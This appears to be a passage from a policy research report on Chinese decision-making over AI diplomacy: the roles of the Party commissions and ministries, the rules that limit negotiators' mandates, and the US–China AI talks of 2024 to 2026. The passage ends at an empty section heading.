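Tsai's argument also applies less well to AI than to reform or national security. Tsai names Xi as head of the Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but by July 2025 Cai Qi held that post, and Ding Xuexiang heads the Science and Technology Commission. Xi would have to influence the two commissions through Cai and Ding, or by approving or rejecting their decisions. Both men owe their careers to Xi, so his influence is probably strong, but when he has not told them what he wants, it depends on their guesses.

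Xi's limited time also restricts how much he can decide himself. Vanessa Cai reported in the South China Morning Post in 2023 that Xi had chaired 38 domestic meetings between the Party Congress of October 2022 and the following summer break, or about four a month. Those meetings had to cover subjects ranging from the economy to the armed forces. Other people must therefore settle nearly all the details of China's AI policy, whoever makes the final decisions.

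### What ministries and experts settle first

Yu and Ridout wrote their paper for Chatham House, a British research institute, to correct the idea that the Party leadership dictates foreign policy. They apply the model of bureaucratic politics that Graham Allison developed to explain the Cuban missile crisis. It treats a government's policy as the result of bargaining between offices with different interests. They draw on earlier research, official documents and their own interviews to examine ministries, state-owned companies and the governments of Shanghai, Yunnan and Shaanxi.

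Their main example is the Belt and Road Initiative. Xi set a broad goal, and agencies rushed to claim a share of the money. The planning commission coordinates the programme and shares responsibility with the ministries of commerce, finance and foreign affairs. A leading small group meets quarterly to deal with disagreements these bodies cannot resolve. Another 15 agencies help decide which projects belong to the programme. The agencies' priorities can differ. On a high-speed railway, for instance, the finance ministry wants a sound return, while the transport ministry wants fast construction.

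The origin of "Made in China 2025", a plan to upgrade ten strategic industries, shows how top leaders can change who controls a policy without writing its content. The industry ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the plan. The Politburo and the State Council then made the industry ministry share control of both the policy and the budget with the planning commission and the science ministry.

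China's three state-owned oil companies repeatedly prevented the creation of an energy ministry, and five large state-owned power companies slowed climate policy by resisting emission quotas. The heads of the most powerful state companies hold ministerial rank, and these companies often bypass the ministries and speak directly to members of the Standing Committee. The founder of a private AI company has no such rank, so these cases are a poor guide to the influence of AI developers.

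Yu and Ridout's point about expertise is easier to apply to AI. They argue that the leaders lack the time and knowledge to judge a wide range of foreign policy questions quickly, so they ask the ministries for advice before setting the agenda. The questions in an AI agreement can be very technical. For example, somebody has to define a "serious accident" before China can promise to report one within 48 hours, and the members of the Foreign Affairs Commission are unlikely to do it themselves. Whoever writes the definition will decide much of what the promise covers.

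The paper is weakest on the commissions. It calls Yang Jiechi head of the Foreign Affairs Commission, though Yang only directed its office. It also claims that the leadership and the commission almost never resolve every item on their agenda when they meet. Its only source for this is a Foreign Ministry report on Yang's opening statement at talks with the United States in March 2021, which is poor support for a claim about closed meetings in Beijing. The paper also came out in November 2021, before Xi's third term and the reform of 2023. Its examples of bargaining are better evidence, since there are public traces of several of them.

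### How much the leaders care

Yu and Ridout do not deny that the leaders can decide whatever they choose. They say the Standing Committee keeps critical decisions on sovereignty, territory and the use of the armed forces for itself. In areas such as climate, aid and trade, the Politburo ranks issues by their importance at the time, and the leaders settle higher-ranked issues faster.

Trade talks with the United States illustrate the change. Vice Premier Liu He oversaw the negotiations for China during Donald Trump's first term. When trade became less urgent under Joe Biden, the job returned to a vice minister of commerce, several ranks lower, although the subject and the ministries involved were the same.

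The insiders whom Sun quoted in 2011 said diplomatic questions were sorted in a similar way, with only the hardest reaching the Standing Committee. In Tsai's cases, a leader's personal influence also mattered. Food safety enforcement weakened after Wu Yi retired, although the problem was no less serious, because her successors had less influence over the departments.

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, which suggests that the subject is now a high priority, but decisions about AI vary widely in importance. Leaders would presumably decide any limit on military AI themselves and leave the timetable of a training course to officials. Warning a foreign government about an AI accident falls somewhere between, because it looks like a technical procedure but would reveal when Chinese systems fail.

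This account fits more of the evidence than the other three, partly because it is flexible. If a vice premier takes over a negotiation, an analyst can infer that the issue has become important, then use that importance to explain why the vice premier took over. To avoid this circular reasoning, analysts would have to rank the issues by some other measure, such as how often Xi speaks about them, before checking who handles each one.

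### What the 2025 regulations require

The regulations that the Politburo reviewed on 30 June 2025 cover the central commissions and similar bodies. The official summary in Xinhua gives these bodies the following instructions:

| Commissions should | Commissions should not |
|---|---|
| Understand precisely what their own role is | Take over the functions of other bodies |
| Concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks | Overstep their boundaries |
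| Research questions in depth and propose practical measures | Fall into empty formality and bureaucracy |

The summary supports parts of several accounts. The name of these bodies includes "decision-making", which Tsai says the Party added in 2018. Yet they are to "propose" measures, so someone above them may make the final decision. The warning against taking over other bodies' functions implies that some commissions had been doing so, or that the leadership feared they would. If commissions obey the warning, ministries will have more freedom to work out the details of AI policy than they had before 2025.

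The regulations still do not appear to be public, so nobody outside the Party can check their exact wording. By contrast, Xinhua published the full text of the revised regulations on local Party committees in November 2026, less than eight months after the Politburo revised them. Under those regulations, the standing committee of a province should have 11 to 13 members, but no comparable figure is available for the Foreign Affairs Commission.

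Many commentators read the 2025 regulations as a sign that Xi was delegating. Vanessa Cai had described signs of delegation two years earlier, so this was hardly new, although Daily Excelsior, an Indian newspaper, called it a first in Xi's rule. The newspaper also reported speculation that he was preparing for succession or retirement. China.Table's *Despite all rumors* (2025) argues, more plausibly, that Xi delegates because he feels secure and that the rules make his power more permanent.

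Others see the regulations as tighter rules for a system that already existed. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, thought they were probably another way for Xi to ensure that officials fully carried out his decisions. The earlier trial regulations on the Party's working bodies support this reading. They had already restricted the creation of permanent offices for coordinating bodies and required the Party to use an existing body where one could do the job. The Science ministry's role as a commission's office fits that principle.

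The Party has continued to write rules. In December 2025 the Central Committee issued stricter requirements for the Party's working bodies (Xinhua, *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies*, 2025). In November 2026 Xi called for better enforcement of Party rules and closer coordination between them and state law (Xinhua, *Xi urges advancing building of Party regulations, institutions*, 2026). Cai Qi spoke at the same meeting. As part of this series, the 2025 regulations look much less like a sudden change of course.

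The two readings are compatible, because a leader who hands commissions to subordinates has good reason to write down what the commissions may do. Hope and colleagues add that the rules could give more formal authority to Cai, who runs the Central Committee's General Office. In April 2025 Cai had told the Party's general offices, which also support the commissions, to act as political gatekeepers. A ministry's proposal might then have to satisfy Cai's staff as well as the commission.

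A minority thought the regulations were meant to restrain Xi. Burton (2025), in *New evidence indicates China’s Communist Party is reigning in strongman Xi*, saw them as part of an effort to dismantle one-man rule. Hope and colleagues took the possibility seriously without endorsing it. The summary of the June meeting left out the usual references to Xi as the Party's "core" and to his ideology, an omission they found in only three of 28 such summaries. The other two summaries concerned fairly mundane matters, so the omission may mean little. They expected later events to show whether Xi had to follow procedures or hand decisions to others. By the end of November 2025 Guoguang Wu could see no serious challenge to Xi, and in 2026 Xi was still leading the drafting of major Party documents. The evidence since June 2025 therefore favours the view that Xi is delegating under tighter rules.

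### What a negotiator would notice

The four accounts lead to different expectations about how much a Chinese official could agree to in talks on AI.

| If this is how China decides | The negotiator's freedom | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions make policy | Narrow and steady, within the commission's last decision | A commission rewrites a ministry's draft, and new instructions follow its meetings |
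| Xi and the Standing Committee decide | Almost none on subjects Xi has taken up, though large concessions can come suddenly | Positions change after Xi intervenes, before ministries have produced new drafts |
| Ministries and experts bargain out the content | Some on technical wording, little where another ministry would lose | Commissions approve drafts unchanged, and delays follow disputes between ministries |
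| It depends on the issue | Wide on minor matters, shrinking as leaders take an interest | An issue's rank, measured beforehand, predicts who handles it and how closely |

A refusal of the 48-hour clause would fit every row. The Foreign Affairs Commission might have ruled against it, Xi might dislike it, the industry ministry might be protecting companies, or the question might be too minor for senior officials to have considered. Acceptance would be almost as ambiguous. Foreign negotiators learn more from how the answer changes during the talks. If Beijing accepts the clause but excludes factory accidents, the industry ministry has probably won a dispute. If a clause that officials have resisted for months becomes acceptable the day after a summit, someone at the top has probably intervened.

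The best evidence would be successive drafts of a document, with dates and the names of the bodies that changed them. Historians may eventually see some. Until then, the most likely sources are retired officials and leaks, and both are biased. Retired officials tend to remember the decisions they took part in, and people leak the disputes they want outsiders to hear about.

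## Why can a ministry's negotiators not go beyond a cleared position?

Outsiders can rarely identify the Party body that decided a question, but many of the rules that require officials to refer questions to higher authorities are public. These rules explain why the official in the hypothetical AI talks did not accept the 48-hour warning clause on the spot. In diplomacy, a cleared position is one that the responsible superiors have approved for use in a negotiation, and a mandate is the full set of outcomes that a negotiator is authorised to accept. A mandate can be wider than the position a delegation states on the first day, but superiors still set its limits. Party regulations, foreign service discipline, treaty law and the division of work between ministries all restrict what the official may accept.

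### The duty to ask first

The broadest restriction comes from the Party's regulations on requesting instructions and reporting on major matters, in force since 31 January 2019. An organisation that requests instructions has to wait for an answer, while one that reports need only inform its superiors. A matter is major if it exceeds the authority of the organisation or official dealing with it, or falls within that authority but has wide effects.

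Article 12 lists subjects that Party organisations must take to the Party Centre, including diplomacy and national security. Other articles keep the Politburo from having to decide every question on these subjects. Article 11 allows the Party's coordinating bodies, which include the central commissions, to receive and settle requests within their remit. Article 13 exempts routine work and questions the superior has already clearly answered. For example, a delegation that already has a clear answer on reporting deadlines can use it without asking again.

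The regulations also instruct the coordinating bodies and central departments to specify which matters in their fields must be referred upwards, and every Party organisation to draw up its own list of such matters. A foreign negotiator would learn a lot from the lists that cover diplomacy and AI, but such documents are normally internal.

An official must submit a request before acting, and early enough for superiors to consider it. If an emergency leaves no time to ask, the official must act and refer the matter afterwards, but talks about AI can usually adjourn while negotiators ask. Requests normally go up one level at a time, in writing. If a request is urgent, an official can telephone and send the written version later, so an overnight answer is possible. Each extra level adds delay, because an organisation that passes a request up must study it and add its own recommendation. The regulations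 require superiors to handle urgent requests quickly but set no general time limit.

The duty also falls on individuals, as it does under the Party Constitution. Article 44 of the regulations provides for sanctions against people who decide matters reserved for the Party Centre or fail to ask when they should. It also provides for sanctions against officials who avoid responsibility by pushing disputes upwards, so asking about everything is risky too. Most negotiators would probably still prefer to ask too often, because an unnecessary question only causes a few days' delay, while someone senior has to withdraw an unauthorised promise to a foreign government.

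### The maxim of limited authority

Article 4 of the regulations requires officials to remember that their authority is limited. Chinese diplomats were using almost the same words decades earlier. Pekingnology's *How Zhou Enlai stopped a Chinese diplomatic escalation with Britain in 1962* translates a memoir by Xiong Xianghui, who was China's chargé d'affaires in London in 1962. When Britain abruptly postponed a visit by a Chinese vice minister of foreign trade, Xiong wanted to protest on the spot, but expressed only personal regret because of his "limited authority in diplomatic work".

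Xiong then asked Beijing for permission to lodge a strong protest, and proposed that China also cancel the visit and buy less from Britain. The Foreign Ministry rejected all three ideas. It told him to repeat his regret in the government's name and to leave out a remark about reserving the right to comment further. Xiong learned a year later from Premier Zhou Enlai that the foreign and trade ministries had at first agreed with his proposals, but Zhou had stopped them.

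Zhou's instructions for talks with the United States in Geneva in 1955 were much more detailed. In *Cable from Pu Shouchang to Qiao Quanhua, 'The Premier's Specific Instructions'*, Pu (1955) passed on orders to write the Chinese ambassador's speeches for the first two days. The drafts had to allow for the Americans accepting a second agenda item, rejecting it or asking for a day to think. The ministry's Party committee was to check them before Zhou did. The second day's speech announced that China had approved the departure of nine Americans and was releasing three convicted Americans early. Zhou had already cleared this concession when the talks opened, so an American who judged the ambassador's mandate by his first speech would have underestimated it.

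Both episodes date from Zhou's time, and nothing comparable is available for recent AI talks. But the principle is still official doctrine. The Foreign Relations Law places all foreign work under the Party's centralised leadership, and an official text translated by CSIS, a US research organisation, says that "diplomatic authority lies with the Party Central Committee". In *Strengthen CPC Central Committee Leadership over Foreign Affairs*, the published summary of a 2018 speech, Xi (2022) called for inspections and follow-up to ensure that officials carried out central decisions in full. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping puts out a call to diplomats* thought a similar appeal was meant to override the separate interests of agencies involved in diplomacy.

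Wang Yi repeated the message to China's heads of mission in April 2025, telling them to align their thinking and actions with the leadership's assessments, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Convenes Conference for Chiefs of Overseas Mission* (2025). Although speeches like these set no procedure, they suggest that superiors would treat an unauthorised concession as disloyalty as well as a mistake.

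The same principle applies to the foreign minister. Zhang (2018), in *The Evolution, Characteristics and Challenges of Contemporary China's Diplomatic System*, explains that any decision-making power the minister has comes from personal standing rather than from the post. Wang's Politburo seat gives him more standing than most of his predecessors had, but a vice minister leading a delegation cannot rely on his standing.

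### Who approves a treaty

If the talks are meant to produce a binding agreement, state law also applies. The 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties requires different approvals depending on the name in which China signs.

| China signs in the name of | Who decides on opening talks and signing | Who approves the Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| The People's Republic of China | State Council, on a recommendation from the Foreign Ministry or from another department jointly with it | State Council |
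| The Chinese government | State Council, on a recommendation from the Foreign Ministry or from another department that has consulted it | State Council; for specialised technical agreements, the department, if the State Council consents |
| A single ministry | The ministry, within its own field; the State Council if the matter is of major importance or affects other departments | The ministry, consulting the Foreign Ministry when necessary |

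Under Article 5, if talks require a major change to a draft the State Council has approved, the new draft has to go back to the State Council. The law does not define "major". In an agreement on warnings, cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 48 would probably qualify, since the deadline is the substance of the promise, but replacing "promptly" with "without delay" would not.

The 1990 law does not mention the Party, but its implementing regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2023, do. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), officials should report treaties involving vital national interests, in fields including politics, diplomacy, the economy and security, to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them. "Report" could mean something weaker than asking for approval, but a ministry would be very unlikely to sign such a treaty before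 it knew the leadership's reaction.

The 2022 regulations also require the departments' lawyers to review a treaty before signature and to consult the Ministry of Justice if it conflicts with Chinese law. According to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), the regulations set time limits for steps such as starting negotiations and signing. A minister who returns from abroad with an unexpected offer therefore has to meet these deadlines as well as persuade superiors.

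### Understandings that are not treaties

Governments often put early agreements on a new technology into joint statements that create no legal duty. The treaty law applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature, so it would not cover a statement that both governments "intend" to warn each other, provided neither side meant the text to be binding. The 2022 regulations implement that law and presumably have the same scope.

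The Party's rules cover more than the state's treaty procedure. Under the 2019 regulations, the duty to ask for instructions depends on the importance of a matter, not the legal form of the result. Foreign-affairs discipline applies even to remarks over dinner. A non-binding understanding can therefore avoid the State Council's treaty procedure and ratification by the legislature, but still need clearance from a commission or the Party's leaders. Replacing "shall" with "intends to" makes the lawyers' work easier, but it may save foreign negotiators little time if Beijing is worried about the information China would have to disclose.

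### What another ministry controls

Even a ministry with a broad mandate cannot promise what another ministry controls. Under the treaty law, an agreement between ministries goes to the State Council if it touches on another department's powers. The 2019 Party regulations have a similar rule for matters that cross several fields. The Party organisations concerned make a joint request to their common superior and name one of themselves as the lead. They are supposed to agree first, and if they cannot, the request has to explain the disagreement.

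Other ministries hold so many of their own talks abroad that Zhang describes their international departments as "mini" foreign ministries. When Zhang was writing, only about half of the 5,000 people working in China's missions abroad came from the Foreign Ministry, and the rest reported to their own head offices. Critics have nicknamed the Foreign Ministry the "Ministry of Foreigners" for supposedly favoring the other side. Zhang asks whether the ministry really negotiates with its foreign counterparts or with its peers in Beijing.

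A promise to report AI incidents would require a lot of the second kind of negotiation. The following list shows which bodies would need to consent, as inferred from their general responsibilities.

| What the promise would require | Whose consent it would need |
|---|---|
| Incident reports from chatbots and other public services | Cyberspace Administration |
| Reports from research laboratories | Science ministry |
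| Reports from factories and industrial users | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Details of a criminal investigation, for example into a hacked model | Ministry of Public Security |
| Release of sensitive technical information to a foreign government | Ministry of State Security |
| Incidents involving military systems, if the promise covers them | Central Military Commission |
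| A contact point for warnings, and the wording of the text | Foreign Ministry |
| New duties for companies that conflict with existing law | Ministry of Justice for advice; the legislature to change the law |
| The agreement as a whole | State Council, if it is binding; the Party Centre or a commission acting within its remit |

A delegation can shorten the list by adding that each side will act "in accordance with its national laws", which leaves every ministry's existing rules in place. The other side then receives only warnings that Chinese law already allows officials to send.

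### A two-level game with invented numbers

The American political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of double negotiation in 1988 as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with the foreign side at one table and, at a second, with the people at home who must approve the deal. Putnam called the set of deals those people would approve a win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Much of Putnam's discussion concerned legislatures and interest groups in democracies, but the people at the second table can also be ministers and Party leaders.

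A mandate can be narrower than a win-set because it contains only what superiors have already approved, while the win-set also contains what they would approve if asked. This gap can prevent a deal that both governments want.

Suppose the United States and China are discussing how quickly each must report a serious AI accident. The numbers here are invented. Washington wants news early and will accept any deadline up to 48 hours. Chinese officials need time to establish the facts, but China's leaders would accept 36 hours or more if asked. The leaders have cleared their delegation only for 72 hours or more.

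Any deadline between 36 and 48 hours would satisfy both governments. The Chinese delegation cannot accept one, because the shortest deadline in its mandate is 24 hours longer than the longest Washington will accept. Better arguments would not help, because even if the delegates were persuaded, they would lack the authority to agree. The Americans may conclude that China does not want an agreement, which in this case would be wrong.

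A referral to Beijing can change the mandate, though it may not produce a deal.

| What happens after the referral | Deadlines the delegation can accept | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders clear everything they would accept | 36 hours or more | 36 to 48 hours |
| Leaders keep something in reserve | 45 hours or more | 45 to 48 hours |
| A ministry objects and changes the leaders' minds | 60 hours or more | None |
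| No answer arrives before the talks end | 72 hours or more | None |

In the second case, the referral helps China bargain, because a negotiator who really cannot go below 45 hours is in a strong position to refuse 40. In the third, the referral prevents an agreement that had been possible, because it gives a ministry that had paid little attention a reason to object. The Americans would have trouble telling the third case from the fourth, because both produce a polite promise of further study.

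Leaders may issue a narrow mandate on purpose, to make their negotiators harder to push. A mandate can also be narrow by accident, perhaps because 72 hours was the figure that no ministry opposed and nobody thought it worth asking the leadership about 48. A foreign government can reduce the risk of such an accident by sending its proposed text several weeks before a meeting, so that the Chinese side has time to request instructions while its delegation's position is still open.

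### The trade draft of May 2019

The best-known test of these limits was the 2019 trade negotiations with the United States, which Liu He, a vice premier and Politburo member, led for China. After a round in early April, the White House (2019) reported progress on subjects including intellectual property, forced technology transfer and enforcement, but said significant work remained. By the end of the month the two sides had a draft of nearly 150 pages.

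Late on Friday 3 May, Beijing sent back the draft by cable with heavy cuts. According to Lawder, Mason and Martina's Reuters report *China Backtracked on Almost All Aspects of U.S. Trade Deal* (2019), which relied on six unnamed sources, Beijing had deleted from all seven chapters its commitments to change Chinese laws. Nakazawa's *How Xi Jinping's colleagues rejected an 'unequal' trade deal* (2019) puts the new length at 105 pages. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, said that China was retreating from "specific commitments that had already been made" (quoted in The China Project, *China backtracked on nearly all aspects of U.S. trade deal*, 2019). On 10 May, while Liu was in Washington, the United States raised its tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 per cent.

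Nakazawa writes that Liu's team had exceeded the discretion the Party's leadership had granted. If so, the case is a clear example of superiors correcting a negotiator who went beyond a mandate. But Nakazawa also thinks that, given Liu's closeness to Xi, the leadership must have approved at least the outline of the deal. Dotson (2019), in *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks?*, cites accounts that the text met stiff opposition when it circulated among senior leaders in late April. The early approval and the later opposition can both be true if the leaders cleared the general aims first and saw the detailed obligations only later. State-owned companies that depended on subsidies also had time to object.

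The two accounts differ on Xi's role. Nakazawa believes the other leaders restrained him, while Dotson thinks Xi almost certainly took part in demanding the changes. Dotson also mentions a third explanation, that Chinese leaders overestimated how badly Washington wanted a deal and tried to win better terms at the last moment. The Chinese government denied backtracking in a white paper that June, arguing that parties commonly adjust a text while talks continue.

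Liu's later career makes it less likely that he knowingly made promises without permission. He returned to Washington the week after the cable, and *U.S.-China trade talks stall over draft deal revisions* (Lawder, 2019) reported that he tried to persuade the Americans to accept the changes. In January 2020 he signed a narrower trade agreement for China. The leadership would hardly have given him that job if it thought he had deliberately exceeded his authority. More probably, it had approved a direction and then rejected the resulting text.

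The episode therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim, that Chinese negotiators never put uncleared language on paper. They may draft it, and foreign officials may reasonably believe it is settled. But the draft does not commit China until the negotiators' superiors approve the exact wording. This applied even to Liu, a vice premier who led the talks. The deleted passages were also the ones he had the least power to deliver on his own, because they required changes to Chinese laws, which are the legislature's job.

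### The same limits in Washington

All governments restrict their negotiators, and the United States has written rules for this. Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, American officials need authorisation from the Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary has empowered, before they negotiate or sign a binding international agreement. The request includes a legal memorandum, and other agencies with an interest in the subject give their views. Under the department's manual, negotiators also need further approval before taking firm positions that depart from the authorised ones.

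The need to refer a question home is not unique to China. An American official surprised by a new clause on AI accidents would also have to call home, and could not make promises for the Pentagon or the Department of Commerce. Once negotiated, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, a rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Treaties 1*.

Part of the difference is who gives the approval. American negotiators get their mandate from officials who answer to the president, under a published procedure that identifies who can authorise what. A Chinese ministry's request may go outside the government hierarchy to a commission whose full membership is unknown. The foreign side cannot tell whether the request has reached a junior official in a commission's office or Xi himself, and it may have no way of explaining its case to whoever will decide.

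Chinese clearance also covers more than the American Circular 175 procedure, which is designed for binding agreements. Chinese officials must ask the Party about non-binding agreements too, and about important opinions they express on its behalf. An American delegate who ignores instructions can lose a job, while a Chinese delegate can face discipline from the Party, which controls appointments throughout the state, so moving to another ministry would not avoid the consequences.

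A foreign government may wait longer for China to agree than for the United States, but it has less reason to fear that the agreement will be defeated domestically after signature. The US Senate can reject a treaty, and a new president can abandon an agreement that the last one made. China's legislature works under the Party's leadership and is very unlikely to refuse something the leadership has cleared.

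### Signs that a position has been cleared

Beijing does not publish its negotiators' mandates, so foreign governments look for indirect evidence of them. An account from their own side is weak evidence. In May 2018, a Trump administration official said China had offered to cut its trade surplus with the United States by $200 billion a year. China cast doubt on the story almost immediately, according to Bloomberg's *A Trump Official Said China Offered a $200 Billion Cut* (2018). The official may have misheard, exaggerated or reported an idea that nobody in Beijing had approved. A Chinese readout (a government's published summary of a meeting) containing the same offer would be much better evidence, because Chinese officials have to clear its wording.

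References to an agreement between leaders carry more weight. On 24 July 2026, after Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to implement the two presidents' "important consensus" on AI. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reports that Lin also stressed the guiding role of diplomacy between heads of state. Chinese officials can cite such a consensus when they ask other ministries to cooperate. The statement shows that the leadership had cleared AI as a subject for joint work, but because Lin did not describe what the consensus contained, we can't tell whether the leadership had cleared any obligations.

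A negotiator's title can hint at how much freedom they have to negotiate. Liu had been Xi's "special envoy" in earlier rounds of the trade talks but came to Washington in May 2019 without that title. Dotson saw this as a possible sign that the leadership had reduced his room for manoeuvre. The change was visible before the talks failed, which makes it more useful than most signs that analysts find afterwards.

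The Party's newspaper, People's Daily, sometimes signals how firm a position is by publishing commentaries under the pseudonym Zhong Sheng, which the authorities use to show that the central leadership backs an article. Several appeared in the week after the tariff increase, including one that said China would never compromise on "matters of principle". Such articles are better evidence of a refusal than of a concession, since a government rarely announces in a newspaper how much it is willing to concede.

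For a binding agreement, the other side can also ask for the negotiator's full powers, a document that authorises a named person to negotiate or sign. The premier or foreign minister signs it when China acts as a state or government, and neither of them needs one. The document proves that the person may sign, but not that superiors have approved every line. For a non-binding agreement, there may be no such document, so the foreign delegation has to compare what different Chinese agencies say. When the Foreign Ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry all start using the same number of hours, they have probably received the same answer.

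## What did the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show?

Six meetings between the United States and China, from May 2024 to November 2026, are the best evidence of how these limits work in talks on AI. If the limits are as tight as the rules suggest, Chinese delegations should state general views, send new wording home and leave real commitments to the leaders. They did roughly that. But a delegation would also behave this way if it had little interest in the subject, distrusted the other side, or faced American counterparts who had not worked out what they wanted.

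| Meeting | Who led for China and the United States | Result on AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A Foreign Ministry director-general; officials of the National Security Council and State Department | An exchange of views | Each government separately |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Xi Jinping; Joe Biden | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Each government, in its own readout |
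| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Xi; Donald Trump | A promise of talks between the governments | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then the Chinese Foreign Ministry |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng; Bessent | A first session on AI within the trade talks | Xinhua, then the Chinese Commerce Ministry |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Xi; Trump | The AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The White House, then the Chinese government |
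| Shenzhen, 18–19 November 2026 | Xi; Trump | General agreement on human control of AI | Both sides, in different words |

### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting followed from a promise Xi and Biden had made near San Francisco six months earlier. Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His post was regional rather than technical, and two ranks below minister. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions played only a supporting role. These included the science ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department jointly led the US side.

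It is unconfirmed whether the office of the Foreign Affairs Commission sent anyone. Geopolitechs does not name it among the supporting agencies, but the list is not exhaustive. Its attendance is of limited importance because the delegation included staff from the offices of two other central Party commissions, under their government names, the Cyberspace Administration and the Science ministry. Wang Yi also ran both the Foreign Affairs Commission's office and Yang's ministry, so Yang's instructions would probably have come through him either way.

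The two sides agreed on nothing specific. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

The Chinese delegation, led by a regional department and backed by four technical agencies, seems to have had permission only to listen and repeat known positions. But the Geneva talks are poor evidence that a narrow mandate held it back. American officials had said beforehand that they expected no concrete results, and there is no public sign that they proposed a clause for Yang to accept or refuse. According to Geopolitechs, China used the talks mainly to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used talks on climate, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security. If that is right, holding the meeting gave China most of what it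 wanted.

### Lima, November 2024

Meeting alongside an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for care in developing military AI. They did not sign a document, and each government reported these points in its own readout.

In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean of the State Department had publicly urged China and Russia to make such a statement, matching the commitments that the United States, Britain and France had already made. Xi, who also chairs the Central Military Commission, gave China's answer six months later. An official in Yang's position could not have spoken for the armed forces. Of the two meetings under Biden, Lima fits the claim better, because China took a new position on a grave subject only when Xi was present.

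The delay has another explanation, though. In July 2024 China suspended official arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. That was a political choice, which Beijing announced, and it would have delayed a statement on nuclear weapons however much freedom the negotiators had. China also conceded little. The statement brought no inspections or new legal duties, and nothing suggests that China had planned to let AI launch its missiles. The Americans left the announcement to their president too. Most governments would leave a statement about nuclear weapons to their leaders, so Lima is weak evidence of how China handles smaller questions.

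### Beijing, May 2026

The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China during 2025. The idea of such talks returned at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) raised the question of whether the leaders could get past a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

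The two countries reached a procedural agreement to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent spoke about it first, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed his account on 19 May, four days after the visit ended. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two heads of state had agreed to the dialogue. Guo was answering a question at a daily briefing and named no lead agency, date or agenda.

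Those four days suggest that the dialogue mattered less to Beijing than other parts of the visit. It is less likely that the ministry needed the time to get its sentence cleared, because Xi had made the agreement in person and nobody above him had to approve it. Liu (2026), who compared the two governments' readouts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". A working group on AI was a minor part of that doctrine.

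Little happened in public for two months. The governments had announced few details by 11 July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 21 July Reuters reported that Bessent would lead for the United States in September, but Quartz (2026), summarising that report, wrote that the dates, participants and agenda were still open. Even if a Chinese ministry had been waiting for instructions, the American government had not settled who would come or what they would discuss.

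Each side also gave the other reasons for distrust. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue helps the United States learn where China's AI is going, including its failures and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could reasonably cite that remark as grounds for sending a delegation that would disclose very little. In China, according to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and anyone who believed this had little reason to hurry.

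### New York, September 2026

The first session took place on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States, as part of trade talks. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, led the American one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days after the session, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting doesn't contradict this, because it took place outside that mechanism.

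Neither report names other members of the Chinese delegation. The four technical agencies that went to Geneva may also have been in New York, or the trade officials may have handled AI themselves.

This time the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel that weekend. Within six days both governments had announced such a channel.

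That is fast for a system in which a new clause has to go up through several offices. The Chinese leadership may have cleared the idea in advance, or He Lifeng may have referred it to Xi, who was about to land in Washington with his senior advisers and could have answered within hours. Either would respect the rules on mandates. Referral evidently need not take weeks when the leaders have a summit to prepare.

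Later texts dropped the national security threshold and referred only to "incidents". The vaguer wording could have been chosen because the Chinese delegation lacked the authority to accept a definition, or because the American delegation could not agree on one at home.

### From a director-general to a vice premier

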